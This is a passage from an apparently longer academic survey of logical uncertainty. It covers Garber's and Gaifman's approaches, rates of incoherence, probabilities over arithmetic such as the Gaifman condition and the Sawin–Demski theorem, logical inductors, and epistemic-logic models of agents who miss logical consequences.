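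Others think that Garber was solving a problem that didn't exist. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach of this kind can work and that ordinary Bayesian theory already has an answer. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also denies that there was a real problem, and gives the example of a lottery in which we know for certain that John won, but his chance of winning if the lottery was fair is still tiny. In the same way, a physicist who already knows about the excess of 43 arcseconds can set that knowledge aside and ask how probable general relativity makes the excess and how probable the alternatives make it.

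This seems a good explanation of why Mercury's orbit is still evidence for general relativity, but it helps less with the puzzle about Einstein. To compare the two probabilities, a physicist has to know what general relativity implies for Mercury, and in early November 1915 nobody knew. Until someone had done the calculation, a Bayesian needed some way to represent uncertainty about its result.

Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, observe that no solution to the problem of old evidence is considered definitive. They propose another, in which a theory gains support when scientists become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they already know.

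### Gaifman's finite algebras

Garber's user picks her sentences according to her interests, whereas Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) ties the choice to how much the agent can deduce. Gaifman's agent assigns credences over a finite algebra, which consists of finitely many sentences and everything built from them with "and", "or" and "not". Sentences count as the same if she can prove them equivalent. An entailment constrains her only if she can derive it within her deductive limits, but her credences must be fully coherent within the algebra.

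Suppose that A entails B, but only by way of a lemma C that she has never considered. Her algebra contains A and B and nothing that connects them, so she may give A a credence of 0.7 and B a credence of 0.4. Then someone mentions C, and she sees that A entails C and that C entails B. In the larger algebra her credences must satisfy

P(A) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(B),

so 0.7 and 0.4 are no longer allowed. She has to lower one, raise the other or do both, and coherence doesn't say which. Nor can she get there by conditioning on something she has learned, as Garber's physicist did, because C and its links to A and B were not among the things she had credences about. Gaifman draws the general lesson that credences depend on context. A credence belongs to a sentence as part of a particular algebra, and considering more sentences can change it even if nothing new has happened in the world.

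Unlike Garber, Gaifman also proposes a way to set credences in arithmetic. The agent treats the number in question as a typical member of some class and uses the frequency of the property in that class. Whether a particular 100-digit number is prime is already settled, but about one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so 1/230 is a sensible credence for someone who has not examined it. If she notices that its last digit is 3, she can compare it with numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, of which about one in 92 is prime. After checking that it isn't divisible by 3, she can raise her credence to about one in 61.

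This gives a reason to prefer a probability of 1/10 to one of 0.99 for a late digit of pi, and neither Hacking's theory nor Pettigrew's could supply one. But any number belongs to many classes. The number 2^331 − 1 has 100 digits, so 1/230 might seem the right probability that it is prime. It also belongs to the numbers of the form 2^p − 1 with p prime, which seem to be prime unusually often. Someone has to decide which class is relevant, because full coherence over a finite algebra doesn't determine it.

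### Measuring incoherence

In *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane ask whether uncertainty about mathematics is the same sort of thing as uncertainty about the weather. They start from Savage's worry about the remote digit of pi. In later slides, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019), they describe the challenge as representing uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing.

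The obstacle is that a digit of pi, unlike tomorrow's rainfall, is the same in every possible state, so any uncertainty about it is incoherent.

Seidenfeld and colleagues distinguish two existing ways round this. One is to relax the rules about which sentences the agent must have credences in, as Garber and Gaifman do. The other uses Good's Statistician's Stooge, a character who knows the whole problem and tells the statistician only part of it. If the stooge says only "a digit between 0 and 9" and doesn't mention pi, the statistician can coherently give each digit a probability of 1/10. But she is then ignoring relevant information, and Bayesians usually require people to use all the evidence they have.

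Their own suggestion is to accept the incoherence and measure it. In work that goes back to 1999, they divide the loss that a bookie can guarantee by the size of the bets needed to guarantee it. Carol, whose credences were 0.3 in X, 0.3 in Y and 0.8 in "X or Y", was sure to lose at least $2 on three tickets that each paid $10. Her rate of incoherence is therefore 2/30, or about 7 cents per dollar. This rate is also her distance from coherence. Moving each credence by 0.067, to 0.367, 0.367 and 0.733, makes them coherent, and no smaller change would.

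An incoherent agent can use this measure to make a reasonable choice about a new credence without first repairing her old ones. Suppose Carol now needs a credence in "both X and Y". If she chooses 0, her rate stays at 7 cents per dollar, but if she chooses 0.2, a bookie can use all four credences against her and guarantee himself 10 cents per dollar.

For a digit of pi the measure is less helpful. If the digit is a 7, a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 has a rate of 90 cents per dollar, while a lucky guess with a credence of 1 has a rate of zero. The measure therefore scores the lucky guess as better, which is odd, and the Dutch book argument has the same problem. The agent would also have to know the digit to know her own rate.

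Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel ask why it is better to be less incoherent if one will be incoherent anyway. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), they show that, on suitable measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's credences more accurate. Carol's correction, for example, makes her credences more accurate whatever happens. Her inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between her credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The correction lowers this total from 0.82 to about 0.81 if neither X nor Y happens, from 0.62 to about 0.61 if only one happens, and from 1.02 to about 0.87 if both happen.

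Other ways of becoming coherent can reduce accuracy. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.6 in not-A could become perfectly coherent by being certain of not-A, but if A is true, her squared error rises from 0.61 to 2. In *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018), De Bona and Staffel argue that approaching coherence in the right way brings some of the benefits of reaching it, so the ideal is relevant even to people who will never reach it.

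The measures' guarantee covers every logically possible world. For a provable sentence, the nearest coherent credence is 1, but an agent who hasn't found the proof can't tell that she should move toward it. The measures become usable for logical uncertainty if they are applied to the worlds of Garber's or Gaifman's limited set, because the agent can then work out which way to move her credence. However, they then don't cover logical facts outside that set.

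### Choosing the sentences or pricing them all

Garber and Gaifman fix a limited set of sentences and require credences in them to be fully coherent from the start, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence and has to be coherent only in the limit. Credences in A and not-A that add up to 1.1 today violate Garber's rules but not the logical induction criterion.

Garber's worlds obey the same limited logic as the plausible worlds of logical induction. But Eells's complaint about very long tautologies does not apply to logical induction, because a logical inductor can remain unsure of any particular tautology for an arbitrarily long time.

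Gaifman's use of frequencies also resembles how a logical inductor prices late digits of pi. Gaifman's agent has to choose a class to compare her number with, whereas the traders in logical induction try every class that an efficient program can describe. If numbers of the form 2^p − 1 are prime more often than others, some trader will buy shares in the claims that they are prime until the prices reflect it. This search replaces the agent's judgement, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

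Logical induction compares less favourably with Garber's approach on old evidence. It could represent the case of Mercury, because its atomic sentences need not be about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a version in which some atomic sentences describe the bits of a webcam image and others are sentences of logic, so that a single market learns about both. But they do not prove that a theory's price must rise when the deductive process shows that the theory implies something already observed. In their shorter account, they concede that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent". The update in Garber's example is easy to check, because a single division takes the physicist's probability from 0.2 to 0.43.

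Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor solves the problem only in a weak sense, by finding new patterns in old data. They think a strong solution would explain how to come up with new theories in the first place, as Einstein did, which a brute-force search through patterns does not.

The published logical induction algorithm gives a new trader the same weight whether its strategy would have made or lost money on the days before it joined. The trader can study old theorems and prices, and may profit from doing so, but it has to earn its influence on the market through bets it makes after joining.

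## Probabilities over all of arithmetic, from Gaifman (1964) to logical inductors

Gaifman's 2004 agent has credences in only a few sentences at a time. In 1964, Gaifman had studied probabilities for every sentence of a formal language at once, and logicians have since looked for a suitable one for all of arithmetic. Ideally, it would be coherent and computable, and it would approach certainty about a true general claim as more instances of the claim were verified. No probability has all three properties. A logical inductor need not approach certainty about true general claims. Its daily prices are computable, but they become coherent only in the limit, which cannot be computed.

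### General claims and their instances

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap began the programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. His language had names for individuals and simple properties such as "is red", but no "every" or "some". Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit Gaifman with extending the idea to all of first-order logic.

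The axioms of probability put few limits on general claims. They require "every number has F" to be no more probable than any finite set of its instances, but it could be much less probable. Gaifman's condition, from 1964, closes this gap:

P(every number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(the first n numbers all have F).

Equivalently, the probability of "some number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has F. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, who extended Gaifman's theory in 1966 to a logic with infinitely long sentences, named the condition after him.

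Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.2 to a coin landing heads on every toss and 0.8 to its being fair. After ten heads in a row, her probability that every toss lands heads is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/1,024), or about 0.996, and it tends to 1 as the heads continue. Now suppose she had initially given half of that 0.2 to a possibility in which tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on all land heads but a further, unnumbered toss lands tails. As she sees more heads, her probability that every toss lands heads now approaches only 0.1/0.2, or one half. She is still coherent, but she violates the Gaifman condition, because her initial probability that every toss lands heads is 0.1, while her initial probability that the first n tosses all land heads tends to 0.2 as n grows.

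The condition isn't enough for learning. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair satisfies it, but she gives "every toss lands heads" a probability of 0, and no run of heads can change that. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, show that learning also requires a positive probability at the start. By Bayes' theorem,

P(every number has F, given that the first n do) = P(every number has F) / P(the first n do).

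This tends to 1 exactly when the numerator is positive and the denominator shrinks to meet it.

### Arithmetic held fixed

No set of first-order axioms that is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ... can rule out extra, "nonstandard" numbers that come after all of them. Gaifman and Snir exclude these by assumption, considering only worlds in which the numbers are the ordinary ones. They also add empirical predicates, such as "toss x lands heads", to the language of arithmetic. Toss 13 may therefore land heads in one world and tails in another, but arithmetic is the same in every world.

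In this setting, Gaifman and Snir prove a theorem about learning from experience. If the evidence will eventually distinguish any two worlds, then with probability 1 the probability of each hypothesis tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. Two people who start with different probabilities will also come to agree, provided that neither assigns probability 0 to anything the other considers possible with positive probability. Gaifman and Snir point out that the theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and that "with probability 1" means according to the probabilities the person started with.

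They also find that a probability has to become harder to define as it gives positive probability to wider classes of consistent hypotheses.

But their reasoner has nothing to learn about arithmetic. An arithmetical truth holds in all of the worlds, so it has probability 1 whether or not anyone has proved it. For example, the reasoner can't be unsure about a digit of pi, though it can be unsure about a coin toss.

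### From the Gaifman condition to arithmetical truth

It might seem possible to keep the Gaifman condition while requiring certainty only about what Peano arithmetic can prove. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that this makes no difference. Suppose P gives probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, adds up correctly over sentences that Peano arithmetic proves to be exclusive, and satisfies the Gaifman condition. Then P gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof deals with one quantifier ("every" or "some") at a time:

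1. If a finite calculation can settle A, then Peano arithmetic proves or refutes A. So P(A) is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Take "some number has F", where a finite calculation can settle whether any given number has F. If the sentence is true, Peano arithmetic can prove it from an example, so its probability is 1. If it is false, the probability that one of the first n numbers has F is 0 for every n, by step 1. The Gaifman condition then makes the probability of the whole sentence 0.
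3. "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so P is right about it too.
4. If F contains quantifiers of its own, the same reasoning applies again, because P is already right about each instance.

Arithmetic expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic as the claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove this claim. A probability that satisfies the Gaifman condition still assigns it the value 1, because the claim holds for each number separately.

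No computer can compute such a probability, or even approach it in the limit. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula did, some sentence would be true exactly when the formula failed to pick it out, which is a contradiction. If arithmetic could define P, then "P(A) = 1" would be a formula that picks out exactly the true sentences. So arithmetic cannot define P, even though it can define every computable function, every function that a computer can approach in the limit, and many functions more complicated than these.

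Gaifman and Snir knew this and measured the complexity of a probability only on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 5 doesn't". In familiar statistical models a computer can calculate the probabilities of these sentences, and they determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this restriction defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language. The definable part of the probability covers no arithmetical claims, and by Tarski's theorem no definable extension covers all of them.

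### Random theories and weighted worlds

Without the Gaifman condition, a computer can at least approach a coherent probability. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) does this with a random process that builds a theory one sentence at a time. The process draws sentences from a simple grammar that favours short ones, and keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. If the process runs forever, it keeps either A or not-A for every sentence A. The probability of A is the chance that the process keeps A.

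These probabilities are coherent. A theorem is consistent with every consistent theory, so the process is certain to draw it eventually and keep it. If A entails B, then once A is in the theory, nothing that contradicts B can enter, so B will eventually enter too. B is therefore at least as probable as A. The probabilities are also non-dogmatic, since any consistent sentence has some chance of being the first one drawn.

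No program can run this process exactly, because no algorithm can always tell whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's program builds one random theory after another, searching longer for contradictions each time. It stops building each theory once the theory contains A or not-A, and tracks the fraction that contain A. As the searches get longer, undetected contradictions become rare and this fraction converges to the right probability. The probabilities are therefore limit computable: an algorithm's successive guesses converge to them, but without a known bound on the error at any stage. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant that samples programs instead of sentences.

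Coherent probabilities of this kind can still be strange. Suppose the axioms leave 10^100 sentences, F(1), F(2) and so on, completely open, and we learn that exactly 90% of them are true. The sensible credence in each is 0.9. But if the grammar produces each sentence as often as its negation, Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each one it draws. After about 2 × 10^99 tosses, it has made as many false as it can and must make the rest true. It tends to draw the shortest sentences first, so a toss usually decides F(1), which therefore has a probability of about one half.

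Hutter and colleagues kept the Gaifman condition instead. One of their constructions starts with a list of every sentence that could be true in a world where everything has a name. For each sentence on the list, they choose one such world in which it is true, and give the ith world a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability, so the reasoner can learn any general claim on the list from its instances.

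Hutter and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition conflicts with a stricter requirement, that every consistent sentence should have a positive probability. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" doesn't contradict the Peano axioms, but it is false in every world where those axioms hold and each number has one of the names 0, 1, 2 and so on. It therefore has probability zero, given the axioms, under any probability distribution that satisfies the Gaifman condition.

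Demski and Marcus Hutter debated this in July 2013 in an email list thread called *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*. Demski gave the argument about quantifiers above and concluded that the Gaifman condition seems useless for representing uncertainty about mathematics. Hutter replied that he meant his probability as a model of induction and a gold standard, like Solomonoff's theory of prediction. He granted that his standard is harder to reach, since Solomonoff's is limit computable and his isn't even definable in arithmetic. He also suggested that someone who doubts that 1 + 1 = 2 could treat the Peano axioms as general hypotheses and individual sums as data.

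That suggestion doesn't help someone who accepts the axioms and wonders about the 87,653rd digit of pi, because given the axioms, Hutter's distribution already assigns probability 1 to the correct digit. But Hutter also said he knew of no other method that handles general hypotheses correctly, and this is harder to answer.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

The full Gaifman condition covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. A more modest requirement covers only universal sentences, of the form "every number has F", where a finite calculation can settle each instance. Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that even this leads to trouble. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014). Suppose a reasoner's computable credences converge to 1 on every true universal sentence and also meet some plausible conditions of coherence. Then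 in the limit it must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that…". (An example of this form is "for every number there is a larger prime".)

This can happen with a sentence about the reasoner's own credences. Let P_n(A) be the credence in A on day n and P(A) its limit. Let D be a sentence that is true exactly when, for some fraction q below 1 and some day N, P_n(D) is below q on every day after N.

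Suppose D is true. Then for some q and N, the sentence "P_n(D) is below q on every day after N" is true. This is a universal sentence whose instances a computer can check, so its credence tends to 1. It entails D, so the credence in D tends to 1 as well. But then the credence in D can't stay below q, a contradiction.

D must therefore be false, which makes not-D true. Not-D has the form "for every q below 1 and every day N, there is a later day n on which P_n(D) is at least q". Since the credence in D converges, its limit must then be 1. The reasoner becomes certain in the limit of the false sentence D, and its credence in not-D tends to 0.

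The argument assumes very little coherence, only that if the credence in a sentence tends to 1, so does the credence in each of its consequences, and that the credences in D and not-D add up to 1 in the limit.

Computability therefore conflicts with certainty about true universal sentences even if the limiting probabilities are not fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a very weak form of coherence is enough if the method is also non-dogmatic. In the argument above, the method violates non-dogmatism by giving not-D a limiting probability of 0, although not-D is true and Peano arithmetic therefore can't refute it.

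### Probabilities that respect only proof

Mercier and colleagues start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. Its language should be rich enough for science, which they take to include arithmetic, and its probabilities should be accessible enough for a "learning machine" to use. They drop the Gaifman condition because it makes the probabilities undefinable, and keep two axioms based on proof. Every theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 1, and if Peano arithmetic proves that two sentences are mutually exclusive, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities.

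A limit computable probability can satisfy these axioms. One construction starts with the theorems of Peano arithmetic and goes through a list of all the sentences, adding each sentence if it is consistent with everything accepted so far and adding its negation otherwise. The result is a complete and consistent theory. Giving its members probability 1 and all other sentences probability 0 satisfies both axioms.

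A program can approach this theory by going down a list of sentences and accepting each one until it finds a contradiction, then switching to that sentence's negation and reconsidering every sentence further down. The verdict on the first sentence can change at most once, and on the tenth at most 1,023 times. Every verdict eventually settles, but in general nobody can tell whether it has settled yet.

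Probabilities of 0 and 1 are no use for learning, because conditioning on evidence never changes them. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several complete theories from different empirical starting points and take a weighted average. For example, a theory that begins with "toss 1 lands heads" might have a weight of 0.6, and one that begins with "toss 1 lands tails" a weight of 0.4. Seeing the toss then changes the probability of every sentence on which the two theories disagree. The average is still limit computable.

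They also prove that no probability satisfying the axioms can be easier to compute than this. If an algorithm could calculate P to any desired precision, a program could go through the list of sentences again, choosing either A or not-A each time. The sentences chosen so far have a positive joint probability, so adding at least one of the two options must keep it positive. The program would calculate the joint probability with each option more and more precisely until one is clearly above 0, then choose that option. The chosen sentences would form a complete and consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a theory.

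No algorithm can even produce lower bounds that converge to P. Its lower bounds for not-A would also give upper bounds for A, because the two probabilities add up to 1, so it could calculate P to any precision. Mercier and colleagues conclude that a logically omniscient probability over arithmetic is not only unrealistic but impossible to compute.

### The place of logical inductors

The table compares these proposals with logical induction. The column on non-dogmatism concerns arithmetical sentences that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes.

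| Credences | Coherent | Gaifman condition | Non-dogmatic | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with fixed arithmetic, 1982 | Yes | Yes | No | Not definable in arithmetic |
| Weighted worlds, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | Not definable in arithmetic |
| Random theories, 2012 | Yes | No | Yes | Limit computable |
| Averages of complete theories, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Limit computable |
| Logical inductor in the limit | Yes | No | Yes | Limit computable |
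| Logical inductor on day n | No | No | No | Computable |

A logical inductor's daily prices must be incoherent somewhere, because the theorem of 2026 shows that this is true of any computable credences in all the sentences of arithmetic. Its limiting prices are coherent, and they are limit computable because a program prints out the prices that converge to them. No coherent probability over arithmetic can improve on this by being computable.

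The cost of non-dogmatism is that the limiting price of a true universal sentence stays below $1 if the deductive process never proves it, however many instances the process confirms. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a bound on how far below. For some constant C > 0, every unproved sentence A satisfies

P_∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−k),

where k is the length of the shortest program that prints A. A matching bound keeps the price of every unrefuted sentence at or above C × 2^(−k).

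In the case of Peano arithmetic's consistency, the limiting price of "none of the first n numbers encodes a proof of 0 = 1" is exactly $1 for each n. The price of the claim that no number encodes such a proof might level off at, say, 90 cents. The remaining 10 cents would belong to worlds in which a nonstandard number, which comes after all the ordinary ones, encodes such a proof. That number is the arithmetical version of the unnumbered toss. No calculation will ever rule it out, so traders who bet on it can never be proved wrong.

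Checking instances can't make a logical inductor certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but adding axioms can. Standard set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so an inductor whose deductive process lists the theorems of set theory becomes certain of it. But set theory, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so the inductor's credence in that claim stays below 1.

Keeping non-dogmatism and giving up the Gaifman condition seems right. By the Sawin–Demski argument, a computable reasoner that became certain of every true universal sentence would also become certain of something false, unless it gave up even weak coherence. Staying at 90% confidence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic is a much smaller fault. But the theory doesn't guarantee a probability as high as 90%. The lower bound C × 2^(−k) may be tiny, and no theorem requires a true general law to have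 a high probability after a trillion favourable instances. Hutter's complaint that other methods mishandle general hypotheses therefore also applies to logical induction.

Mercier and colleagues, who do not cite Garrabrant and colleagues, have a more basic objection to anything that is only limit computable. No one knows at any stage how far the current guess is from the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They write that "a miss here is as good as a mile", and that such a probability is as useless for our purposes as one that arithmetic can't define. They accept that statisticians often rely on results about infinitely large samples, but point out that those results usually come with information about how fast the error shrinks.

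This is a fair objection to using a logical inductor's limiting prices. It is less persuasive against the daily prices, which a program can calculate exactly and which are useful in their own right. Suppose a late digit of pi is a 7 and nobody can yet compute it. The limiting price of "the digit is a 7" is $1, while today's price may be 10 cents. That is a poor estimate of the limit but the right credence for someone who can't do the calculation.

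Demski's program also produces daily estimates that converge to a coherent limit. But its estimate for a digit it cannot yet compute depends mostly on how often the grammar happens to produce the sentence about that digit and its negation. Logical induction gives better daily estimates, an improvement that an assessment based only on the limit would miss.

Mercier and colleagues say they don't yet know how to define a computable probability that learns logic. One idea they suggest is to require only that B be certain given A and "if A then B". A logical inductor has to meet this requirement only in the limit.

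The demand for a known rate of convergence is still unmet. Nobody can say on which day a logical inductor's price for the claim that the next unknown digit of pi is a 7 will come within a cent of 10 cents and stay there, whereas a statistician can often calculate how large a sample is needed to bring an error below 1%.

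## Epistemic logic's models of agents who miss consequences

Epistemic logicians study what agents know rather than how confident they are. Solaki's *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (2017) gives the example of a brilliant mathematician who knows all the axioms of set theory but not everything that follows from them. Hintikka's possible-worlds model can't describe such a person, and since the 1970s logicians have tried to repair it by changing the definition of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007) compares four of these repairs.

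### Where closure enters

In Hintikka's model, an agent knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible. Suppose Alice knows the axioms of arithmetic but has never noticed that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The axioms entail that 8,051 is composite, so it is composite in every world she considers possible, and by Hintikka's definition she knows that it is.

This conclusion assumes that every world she considers possible obeys logic, and that truth in all of those worlds is enough for knowledge. The impossible-worlds repair gives up the first assumption, and three other repairs give up the second.

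### Four definitions of knowledge

| Approach | Alice knows A if and only if | Why she doesn't know that 8,051 is composite |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | A is on a list of the sentences she knows | The list includes the axioms but not this sentence |
| Awareness | A is true in every world she considers possible, and she is aware of A | It is true in all those worlds, but she isn't aware of it |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her algorithm answers "Yes" to A | Her algorithm answers "?" |
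| Impossible worlds | A is true in every world she considers possible, including impossible ones | In one of those worlds, 8,051 is prime |

Listing the sentences Alice knows is the simplest approach, but it explains little, because the modeller must already know what she knows to write the list. In a 1986 version, Kurt Konolige generated the list by applying a fixed set of inference rules to some starting sentences. If the rules are too weak to derive everything that follows from those sentences, Alice misses some consequences.

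Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed the awareness approach in the 1980s. In its general form, Alice can be aware of any set of sentences. Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge in 1994. Alice's algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". Halpern and Pucella call it sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences she knows by the standard definition and "No" only for sentences she doesn't.

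The idea of impossible worlds comes from Hintikka's *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975) and from the logician Veikko Rantala. In the general version, each impossible world has its own list of true sentences, which need not follow any rules, so "A and B" can be true there while A is not.

Hintikka wanted impossible worlds with more structure, and found them in what Rantala called urn models. Checking a sentence with "every" and "some" is like drawing balls from an urn. In an ordinary world, the urn's contents stay the same, but in Rantala's models they can change between draws. Someone might draw a white ball, after which the urn contains only red ones. The sentence "there is a white ball, and every ball drawn after it is red" is then true, even if "every ball" was meant to include the white one. Hintikka proposed that such a world can look possible to an agent who can't follow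 enough draws to notice the change.

### When the four agree

If nothing restricts which worlds an agent considers possible, the four approaches can describe the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences, each has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. This is obvious for listing and algorithmic knowledge. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers only one world possible, and exactly the sentences on the list are true in it. In the awareness model, she considers no worlds possible. Every sentence is then true in all the worlds she considers possible, so she knows exactly the sentences she is aware of.

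Models this general impose no laws on knowledge, so an agent can know "A and B" without knowing A, or know both A and not-A.

But an agent who considers no world possible has ruled out even the actual one. Halpern and Pucella show that if she must consider at least one logically possible world, the approaches differ in what they can represent. In the awareness and impossible-worlds models, she then can't know both A and not-A, because no logically possible world makes both true. Lists and algorithms still allow it because they don't depend on worlds, and all four approaches can still represent Alice.

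The awareness and impossible-worlds models also differ from each other on whether Alice must know A if she knows that she knows A. In an impossible-worlds model, she must. "Alice knows A" is then true in the logically possible world she considers, where it means that A is true in every world she considers possible. In an awareness model, she may be aware of the sentence "Alice knows A" without being aware of A, so she can know that she knows A without knowing A. This difference disappears if the worlds she considers possible always include the actual one. In both kinds of model, the only remaining law is then that whatever she knows is true.

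### Why probability separates them

To add probabilities, the modeller assigns weights to the worlds that Alice considers possible, as Williams and Pettigrew do. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Alice must now consider at least one world possible, since otherwise there would be no worlds to weight. For probabilities, Halpern and Pucella compare only the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches, because the other two definitions of knowledge don't use worlds.

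In an awareness model, the awareness condition limits what Alice knows but not her credences. Every world obeys logic, so she assigns probability 1 to "8,051 is composite" even though she doesn't know it, and she always assigns equal probabilities to logically equivalent sentences.

An impossible-worlds model can give a weight of 0.6 to a world where 8,051 is composite and 0.4 to one where it is prime, which seems a fair description of someone who hasn't checked. But it can also represent almost any other set of credences. Suppose Alice gives a weight of 0.8 to a world where A and not-A are both true, 0.1 to a world where only A is true, and 0.1 to a world where only not-A is true. Her credences in A and in not-A are then both 0.9. The weights still add up to 1, but the only limit on a sentence's probability is that it must lie between 0 and 1.

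Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* makes the same complaint about knowledge. If anything can happen in an impossible world, it is easy to model agents who can't make even the simplest deductions, but much harder to model agents who make the easy deductions and miss the hard ones, because chains of easy steps lead to the hard conclusions too.

### Choosing a model

Halpern and Pucella advise choosing an approach according to why the agent misses the consequence.

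An agent may miss a consequence because she lacks a concept. For example, someone planning an attack on a country may be unable to imagine some of the attack's outcomes. An awareness model suits this case if the agent is unaware of certain basic sentences and of every sentence that contains them. Most economists' models of unawareness work this way. Such a model describes the agent from outside, since the missing concept doesn't exist from her point of view.

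An agent may instead miss a consequence because she lacks computing power. If the modeller knows which method she uses, algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. An example is a standard model of an eavesdropper that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao published in 1983. The eavesdropper, Eve, can split joined messages and decrypt a message if she has the key, but she can't break a code. Suppose she intercepts a message encrypted with a key, followed by a greeting with the same key attached. Her algorithm splits off the key and decrypts the first message, so she knows its contents. Without the greeting, the algorithm couldn't decrypt the message, and she wouldn't know its contents.

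If Alice has no idea what method Eve uses, an awareness model is more convenient. Alice can give some probability to worlds where Eve is aware of the message's contents and the rest to worlds where she isn't, without describing how Eve might have decrypted it.

In other cases, such as Alice's with 8,051, the agent understands a question but can't tell which answer is right. An awareness model can represent her situation with a single world, in which 8,051 is composite but she isn't aware of the fact. The model correctly implies that she doesn't know 8,051 is composite, but for the wrong reason, because in it she never considers that the number might be prime. Impossible worlds represent her doubt directly, because the worlds she considers possible can include one where 8,051 is prime.

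It is hard to say what the impossible worlds are like. If Alice understands multiplication and examines the world where 8,051 is prime, she should find that 83 × 97 is 8,051 there too. Halpern and Pucella note that neither Hintikka's urns nor later uses of impossible worlds in the theory of choice explain how to construct worlds for such an example.

They suggest describing the worlds only in outline. If Alice cares whether each of three numbers is prime, there are eight worlds, one for each combination of answers, and the description leaves out multiplication. She knows that only one is possible, but not which one. She can rule out the obviously impossible worlds with a quick test, and others with more thought. Pettigrew's logic student was in the same situation when she began with 16 possible ways for her truth table to come out.

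People can also introduce impossible worlds without noticing. Suppose one rule in a database permits female students to play sports and another forbids female faculty from playing. Someone who applies each rule separately will include a world where a woman who is both a student and a faculty member may and may not play.

### Ignorance and missing concepts

In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) extend the problem of logical omniscience to ignorance. They study three kinds of ignorance: not knowing whether something is true, not knowing a truth, and believing that a truth is false. In the standard model, an agent is ignorant whether A if A is true in some of the worlds she considers possible and false in others.

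In terms of ignorance, omniscience would mean that anyone who isn't ignorant about A isn't ignorant about any consequence of A. This principle already fails in the standard model, though for an unhelpful reason. Alice isn't ignorant about whether it is both raining and not raining, because she knows that it can't be. A contradiction entails every sentence, so the principle would imply that she isn't ignorant about anything. A form of the problem that is harder to avoid remains, because an agent who is ignorant about a sentence is also ignorant about every logically equivalent one.

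To show why this is wrong, they adapt an example that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published in 1984. William III of England knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France." William could know what the short sentence says without being able to entertain the long one.

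Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore give every sentence a topic, which combines the topics of its parts. An agent who doesn't grasp a sentence's topic counts as ignorant of whether the sentence is true. For the third kind of ignorance, they require the agent to grasp the topic, since nobody can believe that a sentence is false without grasping what it is about. Under these conditions, an agent can be ignorant about one of two equivalent sentences but not the other.

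This accounts for William's ignorance but not Alice's. Under their rules, someone who grasps the topic of a tautology is never ignorant of whether it is true, however long it is. Alice understands every word of "8,051 is composite" but hasn't found the factors.

### What the idealisation is for

In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Stalnaker asked what purpose the assumption of omniscience serves. Two possible answers are that it simplifies the model and that it describes an ideal. Stalnaker objected that an agent who knows every consequence of her knowledge has no use for deductive reasoning. The assumption therefore distorts any situation in which agents have to reason, including most deliberation about what to do.

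In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap defends the standard model as a description by comparing it with the idealised models that scientists use. The comparison works well for Zoe, who is ignorant about the yard, but not for Alice, who is ignorant about logic.

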